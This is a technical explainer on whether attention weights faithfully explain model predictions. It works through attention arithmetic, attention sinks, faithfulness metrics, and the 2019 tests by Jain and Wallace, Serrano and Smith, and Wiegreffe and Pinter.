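# Testing whether attention weights explain what a model does, across architectures, tasks and domains

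## What are attention weights, and what would it mean for them to explain an output?

Attention is how a neural network combines information from different parts of its input, such as the tokens of a sentence (words or pieces of words), patches of a photograph or entries in a patient's record. The network represents each part as a vector (a list of numbers), and an attention layer adds these vectors together in different proportions, called attention weights. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so researchers can display them over the input as a heat map. They have argued since 2019 about whether this map explains why the network gave its output, as it appears to.

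Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, show one hotel review with three attention maps, one each for location, cleanliness and service. They hope that such maps could reveal an irrelevant word that influenced an output, or a relevant one that the network discarded, but they warn that attention is not a reliable explanation.

### The weighted sum

Attention in its present form comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every source word instead, and computed a fresh mixture of them before each word of the translation:

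c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the vector that the encoder (the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors) produces for position i, and αᵢ is its attention weight. The network first gives each position a score eᵢ, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, and it makes the weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the input is useful.

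The scores come from comparing each position with a query q, a vector that stands for what the computation needs at that moment. In translation the query is the state of the network just before the next word; in question answering it represents the question. Two scoring formulas dominate. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small trained network, and their method now goes by the name of additive attention:

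eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, preferred scaled dot-product attention, which runs faster:

eᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

The number d is the length of the vectors q and kᵢ. If their components vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls, so they divided the scores by √d to prevent this.

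The vector kᵢ is the key of position i. A transformer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the layer uses those weights to sum the values. In the 2014 translation model, one vector served as both key and value. Because a transformer separates the two, a token's key can closely match the query while its value is close to zero.

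People have read attention weights as measures of importance from the start. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them for the phrase "European Economic Area", which French renders in nearly reverse order, and found that the model put a strong weight on "Area" when producing "zone". They took the plots to show which source positions mattered more in producing each word. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) later called each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". In the translation model, the feature vectors are the encoder's vectors, and each holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its own position. A weight of 0.7 on the third vector is therefore not a weight of 0.7 on the third word.

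### One attention layer, or hundreds of heads

The early tests mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) most closely examined a version in which a bidirectional LSTM (a network that processes a text one word at a time, in both directions, and carries a running state) produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each word has exactly one weight, so it is clear which weights to draw.

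A transformer has many sets of attention weights and no obvious one to examine. Each layer has several heads, each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and within a head every token has its own set of weights over the tokens available to it. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Llama-3.2-3B has 672, with 24 in each of its 28 layers, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). For a text of 100 tokens, GPT-2 computes more than 700,000 attention weights. To draw one heat map for such a model, a researcher has to choose which heads and layers to show or how to combine them. Information also bypasses the attention layers, because a residual connection adds each token's previous vector to the layer's output.

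### A large weight on an almost empty vector

Even inside one head, a token's contribution to the output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a head processes three tokens: a marker for the start of the text, "dull" and "film". Their scores are 2.00, 0.75 and 0.05, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. To keep the arithmetic short, each value vector has two components.

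| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.70 | (0.2, 0) | (0.14, 0) | 11% |
| "dull" | 0.20 | (4, 1) | (0.80, 0.20) | 70% |
| "film" | 0.10 | (1, 3) | (0.10, 0.30) | 19% |

The head's output is the sum of the fourth column, (1.04, 0.50). The last column gives each token's share of that output, using a measure from *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026). The measure multiplies the token's attention weight by the length of its value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two. The shares add up to 1. The start marker would be darkest in a heat map of the weights, but most of the output comes from "dull".

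Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, diagrammed the same situation and then looked for it in BERT, an early transformer for text. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, the markers that separate passages received large weights but contributed little. Weight and vector length were negatively correlated for these markers (a rank correlation of −0.69) and almost uncorrelated for ordinary words (−0.06). The pattern persists in newer language models, where it centres on the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that this token's value vector is 0.05 to 0.30 of the typical length in five open-weight models, so the start marker in the table is a realistic if fairly extreme case.

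Tokens that draw large weights in this way are called attention sinks, and they can make an attention map misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in their contribution measure across all tokens, and 45% when they excluded the first token. Adding the direction of the value vector raised the 45% to 83%. These percentages concern contributions to a layer's output, not to the model's final answer. Sinks also occur in models that answer questions about images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports four such models in which sink patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Gemma-4 was an exception. Its sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's output.

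A token that adds almost nothing to the sum can still control how much the other tokens add, as the start marker in the table does. Without the marker, the softmax divides all the weight between the other two tokens, which get 0.67 and 0.33. The output becomes (3.00, 1.67), about three times as long as before. Cunningham and Muça Cirone saw a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B. As they shrank the first token's already small value vector towards zero, the model's predictions of the next token grew steadily worse.

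### What people claim when they show a map

People who publish attention maps rarely spell out what they think the maps show. People use these maps to support at least four different claims, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

The weakest claim is that the network used information from the highlighted tokens in its computation. Attention weights alone cannot establish even this, because the value vectors also have to carry that information and later layers have to use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for internal vectors in general: finding information in a vector does not show that the model uses it. To test the claim, a researcher has to trace the vectors through the model as well as examine the weights.

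Others go further and claim that the highlighted inputs caused the output. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend a claim of this kind for a corrected form of the weights, which they call efficient attention. They argue that it supplies minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. Testing a causal claim requires changing some weights or vectors inside the running model, holding the rest fixed and observing the output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports experiments of this kind, which first confirmed that the intervention had moved 16% to 24% of the attention and then tested whether the model's behaviour shifted in the predicted direction.

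A third claim is that changing these words would change the output. This differs from the causal claim whenever an input contains more than one sufficient reason for the output. If a review calls a film both dull and tedious, each word may push a classifier towards "negative", so that either one could be deleted without changing the output. Researchers can test this third claim by editing the input and running the model again.

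Finally, someone may claim that the map helps a person understand the model, which only experiments with people can settle.

All of these share a further ambiguity, which *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) raised as an objection to the first round of tests. Someone may claim that an attention map is one explanation among several, or that it is the only one. Finding a second map that fits the same output weakens the claim that the first is the only explanation far more than the claim that it is one of several.

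### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. The claims about use, cause and change all concern faithfulness. The translation researchers of 2014 had evidence of plausibility when they saw that the alignments in their plots agreed with their intuition.

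Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst thing to give this judge. Human approval can't test faithfulness either, because people would have to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

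Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps would not show how the model reached any output.

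Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

"The process that led to the output" is hard to identify in a long chain of matrix multiplications, and recent definitions replace it with something measurable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, importance scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model was exposed to in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) computes the correlation between a method's scores and the measured effects of interventions. These definitions make faithfulness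 testable, but only relative to the interventions that someone chose.

That choice can decide the result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard tests can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Two of the tests they compare are comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well the output is preserved when only those words remain. Even when both tests work correctly, they can disagree about an explanation that picks out only "dull" in the review that is both dull and tedious. The explanation does very well on sufficiency because "dull" is enough for a negative verdict, but it fails on comprehensiveness because "tedious" keeps the verdict negative after "dull" is removed.

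Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a test must justify it by what the explanation claims and what it is for. Their example is the notice that an American lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. For attention, this means that no one can determine whether an explanation is faithful without first specifying which claim they are testing.

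### Two rival measures of importance

To check attention weights, researchers need to compare them with scores for each input obtained another way. Two methods of scoring recur in this literature, and Jain and Wallace used both.

Gradient importance, |∂ŷ/∂xᵢ|, measures how fast the prediction ŷ would move, in either direction, if the numbers that represent word i changed very slightly. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so their version leaves out any influence a word has by altering those weights. Leave-one-out importance instead measures how far the prediction moves when we delete word i and run the model again. If a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full review and 0.60 without "dull", then "dull" scores 0.30.

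Neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a gold standard, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Gradients measure the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, but edits to a sentence are never infinitesimal. Leave-one-out misses the importance of a word when another word provides the same evidence, as "tedious" does for "dull", and removing a word may leave a garbled sentence unlike any in the training data. Still, each method measures something definite. When attention weights disagree with these methods, it shows that the weights measure something different, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

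### Three statistics

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of token pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the three-token table, the rankings by weight and by share of the output agree on one pair and disagree on two, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

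Total variation distance compares two predictions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TVD(p, r) = ½ (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + …)

If a model's output changes from 0.90 "negative" and 0.10 "positive" to 0.60 and 0.40, the distance between the two outputs is ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of attention weights, α and β. It takes their average m = (α + β)/2 and measures how far each lies from it:

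JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), where KL(α ‖ m) = α₁ ln(α₁/m₁) + α₂ ln(α₂/m₂) + …

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical sets of weights and ln 2, about 0.69, for sets with no overlap. Swapping the largest and smallest weights in the table, so that (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.10, 0.20, 0.70), gives a divergence of 0.25. Researchers often report the divergence next to the total variation distance between the two predictions. A large divergence with a small distance means that two very different sets of weights accompanied nearly the same output.

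## What did the first tests measure, and what did they find?

Two papers from 2019 set the pattern for testing attention. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, then altered the weights to see whether the output would change. Working independently, Serrano and Smith removed items from the attention layer's sum until the model changed its decision, as they report in *Is Attention Interpretable?* Both pairs reached sceptical conclusions, though about different claims. They studied small text classifiers, mostly recurrent. Few people now use such models, since transformers have replaced them, so the procedures remain more useful than the numerical results.

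### The models and the texts

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree, at least roughly, with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

They trained models on seven two-way classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and identifying diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also used four question-answering tasks and one in which the model judges how two sentences relate logically. Average text length by task ranged from 8 words, in the simplest task, to more than 2,000.

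Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which combines information from each word and the words around it. For contrast, they trained an averaging encoder, which transforms each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. The averaging models classified text about as well as the LSTMs but were markedly worse at answering questions.

The last step of these models is simple enough to write out. For a two-way task, the model multiplies the weighted sum by a learned vector θ and turns the result into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ):

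ŷ = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ)) = σ(α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ), where sᵢ = θ · hᵢ

Each position therefore has a score, sᵢ, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these scores. If the scores are all the same, the weights don't affect the prediction, which explains much of what follows.

### Agreement with gradients and deletions

For every test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, then computed Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and each of the other two. The table gives the average tau for seven of the twelve tasks, or the range of averages where a task has several classes with different averages.

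| Task | Average length in tokens | Recurrent encoder: gradient | Recurrent encoder: leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
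| Questions about news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Across all twelve tasks, the average correlation with gradients lay between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and between 0.48 and 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.40 means that the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.08 means 54%. Chance would give 50%. The correlation was statistically significant for every hospital record, but for just under 60% of the film-review sentences. Jain and Wallace attribute this to the length of the records, since even a weak correlation is easy to detect across thousands of words.

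Jain and Wallace admit that any threshold for a high tau is subjective, and they rely on comparisons instead. In the recurrent models, tau between gradients and leave-one-out scores was on average 0.20 to 0.25 higher than tau between attention and either measure. Tau between attention and leave-one-out scores was also about 0.375 higher in the averaging models than in the recurrent ones.

Part of the gap between the encoders comes from the arithmetic, though. In an averaging model a word affects only its own vector. With the weights held fixed, its gradient is therefore its attention weight multiplied by a term for the word itself:

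|∂ŷ/∂xᵢ| = αᵢ × |σ′ ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ|

Here σ′ is the slope of σ, and it is the same for every word in the text. The gradient for each word contains that word's attention weight as a factor, so one would expect the two to correlate. Deleting a word from such a model's input also has a larger effect when the word's weight is larger. But in a recurrent model, changing one word alters the vectors at many positions. The gradient adds up these changes, each multiplied by the weight at the position where it occurs, so the weight at the word's own position appears in only one of many terms.

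Kendall's tau has a weakness on long texts because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose that five of the 1,858 tokens in a hospital record determine the diagnosis, and that attention and gradients both rank those five at the top, in the same order, but their rankings of the other tokens are unrelated. Only about 0.5% of the pairs include any of the five, so tau would be about 0.005 even though attention picked out exactly the right words.

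Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower the correlation in this way, but reply that noise alone would not explain why the averaging models do better, or why gradients and deletions agree with each other. But the arithmetic above explains much of the averaging models' advantage. Jain and Wallace also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that attention in recurrent models does not rank all the words as gradients do, but much weaker evidence that it misses the words that most affect the prediction.

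### Shuffling the weights

The permutation test changes only the attention weights and keeps the words and their encoded vectors fixed. Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's weights across its positions 100 times, recomputed the output each time, and recorded the median total variation distance from the original output. Shuffling nearly equal weights cannot change the output much, so they plotted this median against the largest weight in each text. If one word holds most of the weight and drives the prediction, most shuffles should change the output a lot, because they move that weight to another word.

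For many texts, shuffling a model's attention weights changed its output very little. One recurrent model gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with strong attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) repeated the test and also found small changes for tasks with a single input text, even where the largest weight was above 0.75. It found larger changes for tasks with paired texts and for text generation.

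This can happen if the LSTM has encoded the reviewer's verdict in the vector for every word. Each position may then have a score close to −4.6, and the prediction would stay near σ(−4.6), or about 0.01, however the attention weights are distributed. "Waste" may still be the reason all those scores are low, but shuffling the weights can't show this because it doesn't change the encoded vectors.

The clearest exception was patients the model had classified as diabetic, for whom shuffling the weights changed its output substantially. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few tokens are very precise indicators of diabetes, and that the prediction drops when those tokens lose their weight. In the formula, a few positions have high scores and nearly all the others have low ones. A record without diabetes has no such tokens, so all its positions have low scores and moving weight between them hardly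 changes the output.

The correlations do not show this exception. The average tau between attention and gradients was 0.38 for the positive diabetes cases and 0.47 for the negative ones, so by that measure attention looked worse in the cases where it had more influence on the output. Each record has so many tokens that tau mostly reflects how attention and gradients rank words that have little to do with the diagnosis.

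### Searching for a very different map

Random shuffles may miss the alternatives that would embarrass a heat map most, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. They called the results adversarial attention weights. For each text they looked for k sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, as far as possible from the model's own weights α̂ and from one another, that would leave the output within a tolerance ε of the original:

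maximise Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1 / (k(k − 1))] Σ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

The sum on the left is larger when the alternative weights differ more from the original, and the sum over pairs is larger when the alternatives differ more from each other. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the model spreads its probability over many more possible answers and small shifts in each add up. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, and reported, for each text, the largest divergence from the original weights among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

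That divergence was often close to its maximum of 0.69. Texts with a higher maximum weight in the original tended to have less extreme alternatives, but the trend was weak. The diabetes records were again an exception, because for positive cases the search found only weights close to the original, though it found very different ones for negative cases.

In one published example, the model reads a two-sentence story in which John and then Sandra travel to the garden, and must answer where Sandra is. Using alternative attention weights changed the output by 0.003. Both sentences contain the answer, so the weight could move from one to the other without the model losing it. A reader who saw only the alternative weights might well draw the wrong conclusion about how the model found the answer.

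The tolerance also makes alternative weights easier to find when the prediction is confident, whatever role attention plays in the model. The film review's prediction was 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 lets it rise to 0.02. Any weights that keep the average score below about −3.9 will pass. If the prediction had been 0.50, the average score would have had to stay within 0.04 of zero.

Jain and Wallace's search shows that other attention maps can yield the same output, so they conclude that nobody can say the model made its prediction because it attended in one particular way. They acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and critics emphasized this point later the same year. They also acknowledge that a prediction may have several good explanations. They think the model should then highlight all of them, but accept that others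 may be satisfied with a map of one sufficient reason.

### Erasing one item from the attention layer

Serrano and Smith took a different approach, applying erasure to the attention layer. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) had proposed erasure as a way to study a network by removing parts, such as input words or hidden units, and measuring the effect. They had also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal would reverse a decision.

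They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights so that they again added up to 1, and ran the final classification layer on the new sum. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink towards zero in a way that the model had never met in training, and its response might reveal little about its normal behaviour. A line of algebra gives the effect on the summed vector c:

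c′ − c = [αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)] × (c − hᵢ)

The change depends on the erased item's weight and on how far its vector lies from the weighted average. That distance is multiplied by 1.5 for an item with a weight of 0.6, and by 0.11 for an item with a weight of 0.1. But erasing even the item with a weight of 0.6 will do almost nothing if its vector is close to the weighted average.

Serrano and Smith trained 24 models on four large datasets. The task was either to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or to predict the rating of an IMDB, Amazon or Yelp review from five or ten options. Half the models had a single attention layer over all the words. The other half were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentence vectors and another that combined those vectors. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models each erased item was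 a whole sentence.

One test compared the item with the highest attention weight against another item chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more. In the rare exceptions, the two weights were usually close, as one would hope. But many of the differences in effect were tiny, even when the top item's weight exceeded the other's by 0.4.

They then counted how often each erasure changed the model's decision, meaning the class with the highest probability. Serrano and Smith give these results for the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder:

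| Dataset | Only erasing the top sentence changes the decision | Only erasing the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

When exactly one of the two erasures changed the decision, it was the erasure of the top sentence in 74% to 90% of cases. Attention is therefore clearly better than a random guess at finding a sentence that affects the decision. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, which surprised Serrano and Smith because these models usually attend over ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across a text. For example, several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

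If that is right, the last column reflects the texts more than it reflects attention, because no ranking can find a decisive sentence where none exists. As a rough check, Serrano and Smith's appendix repeats the test with the item that had the highest product of attention weight and gradient. In these four models, erasing that item changed the decision in 11% to 18% of texts, compared with 9% to 14% for the item with the most attention, which is a modest difference. The difference was much larger in the Amazon model with a single attention layer and a convolutional encoder, which blends each word only with its close neighbours. Erasing the item with the highest product changed that model's decision in 35% of texts, compared with 8% for the item with the most attention, so ranking by attention missed many single words that could have changed the decision.

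### Erasing down a ranking

Where the evidence is spread out, a test has to remove several items together. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. The ideal benchmark is the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding it would mean trying every subset, which is impossible for texts of any length. They compared attention with three other rankings instead:

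- a random order;
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

This gradient differs from the one Jain and Wallace used. It measures how much the model's confidence in its decision would rise if one item received slightly more weight, so an item that strongly supports the decision ranks high even if its current weight is small.

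Attention usually beat the random order but often did much worse than both gradient-based rankings. In ten of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Any smaller set proves that attention did not put the decisive items first, so Serrano and Smith can make their argument without presenting gradients as a gold standard.

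This holds for one definition of importance, which is support for the model's decision. A sentence that counts against the decision may have a high weight, and erasing that sentence strengthens the decision. The gradient ranking puts supporting items first by design. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention weights could instead be expected to identify the items with the most influence towards any class, and their test would not settle whether they do.

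Attention also did better at the top of the ranking than these results suggest. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than erasing the item with the highest gradient. The gradient ranking must have gained its overall advantage on texts where several items had to be erased to change the decision. Multiplying attention by gradient gave a better ranking than attention alone on this single-item test in every model. *Reading Why* (2026) tested rankings on a transformer, a newer architecture, by deleting single words. A similar product of attention and gradient did better than every other method except trying every deletion.

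Under every ranking, it took a surprising number of erasures to change a model's decision. For some models, the decision on the median text didn't change until nearly all the items were erased, even when the model was attending over hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith doubt that a list of hundreds of words would be useful to anyone as an explanation, even if it were the shortest possible list. The counts exclude texts whose decision never changed, even when Serrano and Smith replaced the attention layer's whole output with a vector of zeros.

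The number of erasures needed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. In models that attended directly over words, decisions changed after far fewer erasures with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention generally matched or beat ranking them by gradient, though ranking by the product of the two was often better than either. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across the vectors of many others.

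These tests may not work on models that write text. Serrano and Smith warn that when the output is one word out of thousands, almost any erasure might change it, so a changed decision is too crude a measure. Jain and Wallace also left out text generation.

### Input words or encoded vectors

Serrano and Smith hold attention to a lower standard than Jain and Wallace. Jain and Wallace correlate attention weights with gradients and the effects of deleting words, which tests whether a weight reflects the importance of a word in the original text. Most people assume it does when they see a heat map drawn over a sentence. Serrano and Smith test only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector that the attention layer received at that position, regardless of what the encoder had put into it.

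When a classifier reads the review "not dull", its encoder may merge the negation into the vector for "dull". If the attention layer then gives that vector nearly all the weight, the classifier can still correctly answer "positive". Deleting "not" from the text would reverse the answer, so a leave-one-out test would count the low weight on "not" as a failure. Serrano and Smith's test instead erases the vector for "not" at the attention layer, which would change almost nothing, so it would count the same low weight as correct.

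Attention weights may therefore correlate poorly with word importance because of the encoder, even if the attention layer weights its own inputs sensibly. Good results at the attention layer would not justify highlighting the words of the review. Jain and Wallace's shuffles and adversarial searches involve both levels, because they keep the encoded vectors fixed yet support a conclusion about heat maps over words. Serrano and Smith's results are harder to attribute to the encoder, because Serrano and Smith judged attention only by how it ranked the vectors entering its own layer, and that ranking still often failed to put the decisive vectors first.

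## Does it matter that other attention patterns give the same output?

Jain and Wallace took their alternative attention weights as evidence that the original weights do not explain the prediction. Their critics Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a demand that explanations be exclusive. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model gave its output because of its attention pattern, a very different pattern would have given a different output.
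2. For many texts, a very different pattern gives almost the same output.
3. Therefore, for those texts, the model did not give its output because of its attention pattern.

Jain and Wallace illustrate this with the "waste" review, where an alternative set of weights highlighted "was" instead. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the model's output.

Their search supports premise 2 for most of the tasks they tried. Premise 1 is harder to defend because it fails for the review that uses both "dull" and "tedious". A classifier may rely on "dull" and still answer "negative" when the weight moves to "tedious". But if the encoder has put the verdict into every vector, the attention pattern makes no difference. The output stays the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

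### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations between attention and other measures of importance convincing. They object only to the inference from alternative weights.

One objection is that attention weights are computed by parts of the model that were trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parts and searched for new weights one text at a time, so they never showed that any model would produce the weights they found.

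Their search also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDB film review has 179 tokens, each with a weight to adjust. To leave a binary prediction exactly unchanged, the weights only have to add up to 1 and keep the weighted average of the positions' scores the same. These two constraints leave 177 independent directions in which to move the weights. So alternatives must exist whatever role attention plays, and only their distance from the original weights needs to be tested.

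The other objection is that attention may be an explanation without being the only one. If an explanation is just a plausible account of a decision, a rival account does not make it false. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree, however, that anyone who wants to know which inputs were responsible for an output can reasonably require the explanation to be the only one. They concede that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention does not show how the inputs led to it. They devised four tests of how far real models can do this and ran them on Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers.

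### The uniform baseline and the seed comparison

Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the ordinary model with the uniform baseline, which is the same model with all its attention weights fixed to be equal. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia records. The drop was smaller for IMDB reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and smaller still for film-review sentences (0.831 to 0.822), hockey and baseball posts (0.942 to 0.934) and AG News articles (0.964 to 0.960).

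They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news tasks from their later tests and kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case. In their view, if attention contributes nothing to a task, getting the same output from altered weights is not evidence against attention as an explanation.

However, a baseline model trained with equal weights can learn to do without attention, perhaps by spreading the evidence more widely in its encoder. A small drop in F1 therefore shows that the task doesn't require attention, but a model trained with attention may still depend on it.

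For the seed comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, then measured how far each model's attention weights diverged from the original model's. The weights were surprisingly stable on the film-review sentences but varied widely on diabetes records that the model classified as negative. Jain and Wallace's search had also found very different weights for these records, a result Wiegreffe and Pinter consider less impressive because ordinary retraining produces a similar spread.

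A drawback of this defence is that if ordinary retraining gives a different attention map for the same negative verdict, the map depends heavily on the seed, and readers should not conclude much from it. Such a change is likely for records with no sign of diabetes, because the softmax must still assign weight to words even when none are relevant.

### Training a whole model to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection about free-standing weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary. A single set of parameters had to produce the alternative weights for every text. The loss for each text was

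L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. The total variation distance penalises the adversary for changing the prediction, and the KL term rewards it for moving its attention away from the original pattern. The number λ sets how much change in the prediction a given shift in attention is worth. The correct labels do not appear in the loss.

For each task, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose average divergence from the original weights exceeded 0.4 (the maximum possible is 0.69).

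| Task | F1, original model | F1, adversary | Average change in prediction | Average divergence in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These adversaries classified about as accurately as the original models, with quite different attention weights. Choosing them by their test scores makes them look slightly better than they are, but their predictions changed little. Even with λ set to 0, when the second model was trained only to imitate the first, their predictions differed by 0.008 to 0.032 on average.

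Larger shifts in attention reduced performance on some tasks. At a divergence of 0.65, the diabetes adversary's F1 fell to 0.690, below the uniform baseline. The IMDB adversary still scored 0.888 at a divergence of 0.69, the top of the scale. Attention was hardest to change without losing performance on diabetes, the task where equal weights had lowered performance most.

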